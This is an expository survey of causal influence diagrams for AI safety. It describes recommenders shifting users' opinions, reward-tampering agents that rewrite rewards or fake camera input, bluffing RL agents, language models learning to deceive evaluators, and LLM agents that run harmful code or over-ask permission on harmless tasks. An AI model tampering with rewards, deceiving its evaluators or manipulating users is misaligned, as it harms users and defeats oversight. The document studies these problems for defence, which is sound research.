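The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions:

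posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

In an invented example of what can go wrong, neutral posts leave a user's opinions unchanged, and she clicks on them 40% of the time. She clicks on polarising posts 35% of the time if she has her original opinions, but 60% of the time once her opinions have shifted. If the polarising posts do shift her opinions, a system that maximises actual clicks will choose them over neutral posts.

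The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on them. Her original opinions have value of control, because the system would do better with a more excitable user. But there is no instrumental control incentive on them, because no choice of posts can change them.

To check whether the incentive is really there, one needs a nested counterfactual, in which the value one sets a variable to is itself the result of another hypothetical. U_{O_d} is the number of clicks if the posts stayed as they are but the user's opinions O were what they would have been after posts d. An instrumental control incentive on O exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

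E[U_{O_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Here the optimal policy shows polarising posts, so E[U] is 0.60. Let d be neutral posts. The user still sees polarising posts, but with the opinions that neutral ones would have left her, and clicks 35% of the time. The two values differ, so the incentive is present. The calculation also divides up the advantage of polarising posts over neutral ones:

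Through opinions: 0.60 − 0.35 = +0.25

Directly: 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05

Total: 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path then leads from the changed opinions to the reward. Neutral posts score 0.40 and polarising posts 0.35, so the system chooses neutral ones. The fix can fail if engineers keep retraining the prediction model on recent clicks, because it will learn from users whose opinions have already shifted, and its estimate for polarising posts will climb towards 0.60. Everitt and colleagues suggest estimating the clicks each post would get if a user saw it individually.

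### Reward tampering

A system can also raise its score by interfering with whatever calculates the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks and changes to favour diamonds if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The diagram has a path from the agent's action through the future reward function to the reward, so tampering may increase the reward. The table gives the optimal behaviour of an ordinary agent and of four redesigned ones.

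| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds | |
| Its current reward function, allowing for later changes in its own goal | Avoids the user, protects the mistaken reward function and gathers rocks | The reward function scores only the state of the world, has no separate effect on it and carries no information about it |
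| Its current reward function, planning as if its goal would never change | Does not avoid the user, and so ends up gathering diamonds | The reward function scores only the state of the world and has no separate effect on it |
| The user's true wishes, learned from the user's feedback | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | The designers have correctly described how feedback relates to wishes, even after tampering |
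| The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds and gathers them | The agent can learn how the user makes corrections, and this works the same way in the hypothetical case |

The second and third designs use the same reward function and differ only in how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues draw the second by treating the agent at each time step as a separate agent with its own goal. The last design uses Balke and Pearl's twin network to work out what would have happened under the safe policy.

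Each of these fixes has a drawback. An agent that ignores future changes to its goal will not defend its reward function against accidents. An agent that learns the user's wishes has a reason to seek information and might interrogate the user forcefully to get it. An agent using the hypothetical reward function may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

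The agent may instead falsify the reward function's input. In a second version of the grid, it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than from the raw image, because an agent that predicts well needs to track where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function decodes those beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to alter the model that forms them. None of these designs addresses whether the user specified a good goal.

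### Path-specific objectives

In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned the remedy for the click example into a general method. The designer names a "delicate" variable, such as a user's opinions, that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. Training then rewards the agent only for effects of its actions that do not pass through that variable. Pearl had defined such path-specific effects in 2001. In the click example, the objective drops the +0.25 that polarising posts gain through opinions and keeps their −0.05 effect through other paths, so neutral posts score higher.

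The designer has to know which paths to block and be able to estimate the remaining effect. Carey notes that statisticians have criticised nested counterfactuals because they combine the results of incompatible interventions. No experiment can show a user polarising posts while keeping her opinions as they would have been had she seen neutral posts. Showing polarising posts to new users gives a reasonable estimate if the designer also assumes that opinions change slowly.

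Removing an agent's incentive to change users' opinions also does not stop it from changing them by accident. Suppose a third kind of post got clicks 45% of the time from users with their original opinions, and also shifted those opinions. A path-specific objective would select it for its direct appeal, and opinions would shift as a side effect. The method therefore suits variables that an agent is unlikely to disturb by accident. Carey's thesis adds a fifth concept, the impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as deliberate influence.

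### Several agents, intention and deception

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003, and in 2023 Lewis Hammond and colleagues added Pearl's structural equations to create structural causal games. Each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Each agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so analysts usually look for an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. They must also specify whether the agents know about an intervention before choosing their policies. For example, a subsidy changes only the payments if it is secret, but it can also change the agents' policies if it is announced beforehand.

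Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used these games in 2023 to define deception in terms of intention and belief. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its policy if some other policy would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. One agent deceives another about a false statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, and the other believes the statement but the deceiver does not. This excludes honest mistakes and accidental misleading.

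In one of their examples, a defender is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise. She knows which she is, and either holds her position or retreats. An attacker sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 if she isn't attacked, plus 1 if she holds when strong or retreats when weak. Suppose the attacker attacks only if she retreats. A weak defender then gets 1 by retreating and 2 by holding, so she holds. She would get 3 by retreating if he were certain to stay away, so her reason for holding is to keep him away. He acts as he would if he had seen that she was strong, when she is in fact weak, so she has deceived him.

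Ward and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play the defender, and it learned to bluff. It stopped bluffing under a path-specific objective that left out the benefit of influencing the attacker. They also fine-tuned language models to give answers that an evaluator would judge true. The models learned to deceive the evaluator, and a path-specific objective reduced this too. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so they can be applied to systems whose internal states nobody can read, but critics may doubt that acting as if something were true is enough for belief. Carey proves that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility.

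The problem with the evaluator is more general. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use CIDs to study whether training can guarantee that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. During training, a system that reports its beliefs can earn the same reward as one that predicts which answers the developers would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would succeed, and it does not cover methods that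 inspect a system's internal workings.

### Hand-drawn graphs and imperfect agents

Every result so far depends on a graph that somebody drew. Everitt and colleagues concede in *Agent Incentives* that the method requires knowing the causal relationships, but argue that many of them follow from design choices. This argument is strong for the arrows into the decision and the reward, since engineers choose the system's inputs and write its objective, but weaker for the rest of the graph. Whether posts change opinions, for example, is an empirical question, and leaving out a real arrow can make a dangerous system look safe. Adding a doubtful arrow between two variables in the environment is safer because it can only produce false alarms, but a graph with every possible arrow rules out almost no incentives.

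Some recent work automates part of drawing an influence diagram. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph. Each variable that contributes value of its own gets a utility node, with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. The user still has to supply the causal graph and identify which variables contribute value. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind, tries to infer the diagram from experiments.

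Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw the diagram itself. Before starting a task, the model lists the relevant variables, decisions and goals and connects them with arrows, while a program checks for cycles and disconnected parts. The diagram then goes into the model's prompt as text, and the model can revise it after each step. Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on 4,050 cases of harmful code. GPT-4o refused 18% of them with a basic prompt, 31% with a prompt that stressed safety and 47% with a diagram. It ran the code and did the harm in 70%, 54% and 42% of cases, respectively. In a test with phone tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the risky ones when it used diagrams. However, GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless phone tasks with the method, mostly because they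 stopped to ask permission before reading messages. The gains are substantial, but the experiments do not test the incentive theorems. The program checks only whether the diagram is well formed, so a diagram can pass even if it has the wrong causes in it.

The assumption of optimal policies is harder to defend. A recommender that has never tried polarising posts may never discover that they work, so a real system can lack an incentive that its diagram correctly allows. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues accept that the analysis matters mainly for systems capable enough to exploit what the graph permits. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, relax the assumption by extending the models to repeated decisions by agents with limited memory. The extended models include what the agent remembers and the resources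 needed to remember it. The modelled agent still makes the best use of what it has, but a trained network may not.

Imperfect training can also produce behaviour for which the diagram shows no incentive. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. The grade predictor gains nothing by using gender, but it could still learn to use it from a spurious pattern in a small sample. The utility node also usually represents the training objective, which may differ from the goal the system learns. A system that learned the goal of keeping users agitated, because agitated users clicked more in its training data, could still pursue that goal after the developers removed every path from opinions to the reward.

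## What makes a system an agent, and whether agents must learn causes (from 2018)

Causal influence diagrams describe what an ideal agent would do, however it works internally. Whether a trained network has learned anything about causes is a separate question, and for years Pearl's answer was no. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie sort causal questions into a three-level "ladder of causation": seeing (conditioning), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). They placed the machine learning of the time on the lowest level. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large datasets, "amount to just fitting a curve to data". Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* repeats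 Pearl's story of a program that observes a rooster crowing before every sunrise and concludes that the crowing causes the sunrise.

The mathematical argument is that the same observations can fit graphs with opposite arrows, as in the gum example, so a system that only observes cannot in general work out the effects of acting. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that this holds for almost all causal models.

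Language models led Pearl to revise the argument. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), he described trying one of the book's examples on ChatGPT. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal, and either shot would kill him. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second soldier would still have killed him. Pearl conceded that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because text can contain causal knowledge that people have already worked out.

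Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. He reported no test of this prediction. Pearl placed reinforcement learning at level "one and three-fourths". A reinforcement learning system learns the effects of actions it has taken, but in Pearl's view it needs a causal model to predict the effect of an untried action or of two actions together.

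In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Making Sense, Pearl argued again that more data and computing power will not give language models general intelligence. The blog post *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026) relays a medical example of this argument, in which language models never see hospitals' raw data on treatments and instead read doctors' interpretations. But second-hand knowledge can be correct, and medical students acquire much of theirs this way. A better test of whether a system understands causes is how it behaves when those causes change.

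### Finding the agents in a system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators, uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

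Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. By the same reasoning, a fixed network that changes its behaviour when someone tells it about the rewiring would be an agent.

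Kenton and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to find agents by experiment. Each ordinary variable V has an extra parent Ṽ, its mechanism node, which represents the rule by which V depends on its direct causes. Setting V changes a single event, but setting Ṽ changes the rule for every occasion, so an agent has a chance to learn of the change and adapt. In Pearl's models, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, but a change in what an agent's actions do can alter the rule by which the agent acts. Mechanised graphs therefore allow arrows between mechanism nodes.

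In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse may slide the opposite way. Cheese is in one of the outer squares, usually the right one. The first row below gives the original set-up, and each other row changes one mechanism.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
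|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that knows about the changes goes right in the first case and left in the other two. An experimenter who did not know that the mouse was an agent could discover it as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Here the mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanism for the ice and to the one for the cheese.
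2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the variable at its start off from its own effects and repeat the test. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the response to the cheese survives.
3. Cut the variable at the arrow's end off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, its rule stops responding to the cheese. It was therefore adapting because of the consequences of its choice.

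An arrow that remains after step 2 but disappears in step 3 runs from a utility node's mechanism to a decision node's mechanism. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram if, among other conditions, the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule, and the agents know about these changes and always respond optimally. The procedure can fail when agents share a goal. For example, it treats a person and a robot that serves the person's preferences as one agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true utility is missing from the model, the procedure will label its direct causes as utilities.

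Mechanised graphs also expose a weakness in the incentive tests for causal influence diagrams. In the click example, suppose developers train the click predictor on past users. A change in how people react to posts then changes the predictor, which changes the recommender's policy. As a result, the recommender responds to its influence on opinions, although the ordinary diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

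Overlooking an agent can cause a different error. In actor-critic learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses actions using those predictions. A diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, which is wrong. The discovery procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent tests do not apply. Treating the whole system as one agent gives the right answer.

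### Comparing decision theories on one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the decision rule in a mechanised graph to compare the decision theories discussed earlier. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and FDT intervenes on the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule is the common cause of the decision and the prediction, so intervening on it changes both.

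On this account, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, it chooses a rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". Second, its graph contains logical as well as physical causes. Separating these features gives six theories. The last column shows the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player runs the same source code as the agent.

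| Theory | What it calculates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D, Obs] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), Obs] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), Obs], logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given D̃] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
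| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(D̃)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(D̃)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem using only Pearl's physical causation, because the predictor responds to the agent's rule. Logical causation makes a difference in the twin case. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The source code compiles into one policy for the agent and an identical one for the twin. On a physical reading, an intervention changes only the agent's compiled policy. If the twin cooperates with probability p, then

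Cooperate: 2p

Defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. On a logical reading, the intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere. An arrow then runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1.

FDT still lacks a way to find the logical graph, and MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with CDT. An experimenter could learn what CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results, and what updateless CDT needs by assigning decision rules instead. No such experiment can make the same code compile differently everywhere, including in a distant twin that the experimenter never touches. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute, since it needs only observations of agents and their rules and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider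 poorly defined. If that is right, a designer who wants FDT's choices can usually avoid logical counterfactuals.

### Must a robust agent learn causes?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts when causes change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to adapt well. They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables have a fixed but unknown causal graph. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable, shifting its value or adding noise, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then choose a policy without further practice.

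Their theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its success, as when a program labels images. In almost all such cases, the agent's policies are enough to identify the whole causal graph and its probabilities, over every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average.

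The proof shows how a researcher who knows the variables and the utility function could extract the graph. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller for patients who may have two hidden diseases, X and Y. In an invented version of this example, the painkiller is worth +3 to a patient with only Y and −1 to a patient with neither. The researcher wants to know r, the probability that a patient has Y after someone has removed X.

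The researcher tells the doctor that, with probability q, each patient has had X removed, and otherwise both diseases. The expected value of prescribing is

q(3r − (1 − r)) − (1 − q) = 4qr − 1

The researcher raises q until the doctor starts to prescribe. If this happens at q = 1/3, then r must be 0.75. The researcher repeats the procedure with X present in everyone. If the probability of Y is different this time, X influences Y. Similar experiments in the other direction test whether Y influences X. The researcher observes only the doctor's decisions, never either disease.

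Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose "regret", the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, is at most δ. When δ is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. They also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can compute an optimal policy for any of these interventions and any goal that depends on the variables in the model, or an approximately optimal policy if the model is only approximately correct.

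They tested the extraction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. When regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method still found the correct graph about 90% of the time. The agents were simulations that picked at random among sufficiently good decisions, so the experiment supports the method but gives no evidence about what trained networks learn.

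The theorem supports Pearl's view that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge. It also weakens the case that deep learning cannot acquire such knowledge, because the theorem applies to any sufficiently robust agent, however its developers built it. It does not show whether any existing system is robust enough. Pearl's old argument still applies to training. If the data do not determine the direction of a causal arrow, no training method can guarantee robustness to every change.

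A sceptic may object that the premise contains most of the conclusion, since choosing well under every intervention is already a skill on Pearl's second level. Richens and Everitt can reply that the premise concerns only the agent's decisions, while the conclusion covers relations among variables the agent may never observe. A more serious limitation is that the agent must be robust to every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to have learned part of the graph, but they do not prove it.

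### New goals instead of new environments

A follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent can now affect its surroundings, which it observes completely. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

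√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if n is 101, and 2.4 if n is 1,001.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent might repeat an action 100 times and try to get a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one goal. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the result occurs. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any such probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may reveal nothing about them.

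They tested this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered model still became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

This kind of world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It would need that knowledge only if someone intervened on one of them. An agent can therefore be good at new goals and still fail when its environment changes. This is close to Pearl's description of reinforcement learning as not quite on the second level.

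*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to settings with incomplete observation and randomness. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem proves that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

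### Interventions inside a neural network

Researchers can intervene on a network's internal activity to find out what it uses. Pearl's methods suit a trained network unusually well because researchers have its equations, can set any internal value, and face no confounding from hidden common causes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers compute the output.

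Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When they replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with activity representing California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model first identified the state and then used it to find the capital.

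Pearl's direct and indirect effects make such results measurable, and Jesse Vig and colleagues applied them to language models in 2020. Let x be the question about Dallas, x′ the same question about Oakland, and M the activity representing the state. Y is the score that the network gives to "Sacramento":

Total effect: Y(x′) − Y(x)

Indirect effect through M: Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)

Direct effect: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)

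If patching M alone raises the score almost as much as changing the city does, M is enough to produce most of the effect. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because M may interact with other parts of the network. Both effects are nested counterfactuals, like the one in the click example, but here researchers can measure them directly because they can rerun the network on the same input.

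Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

Patching can also mislead. It may put the network into a state that never arises in normal use. Other parts of the network sometimes compensate for a disrupted component, so a small effect does not prove that the component is unimportant.

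A more basic problem is deciding which internal activity corresponds to which variable. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's variables to patterns of activity, swap those patterns between inputs, and count how often the output changes as it would under that algorithm. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues tried this with very flexible ways of matching, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The output changed as predicted 100% of the time even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task, so the matching procedure had supplied the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted matching can map any network to any algorithm, which recalls MacAskill's worry that a physical process runs many algorithms at once.

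Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple matches, usually linear ones, but they must then assume that networks store information in a simple form. Richens and colleagues add that using such interventions to prove that a network has a world model risks being circular, because expecting the network to adapt sensibly to them comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model.
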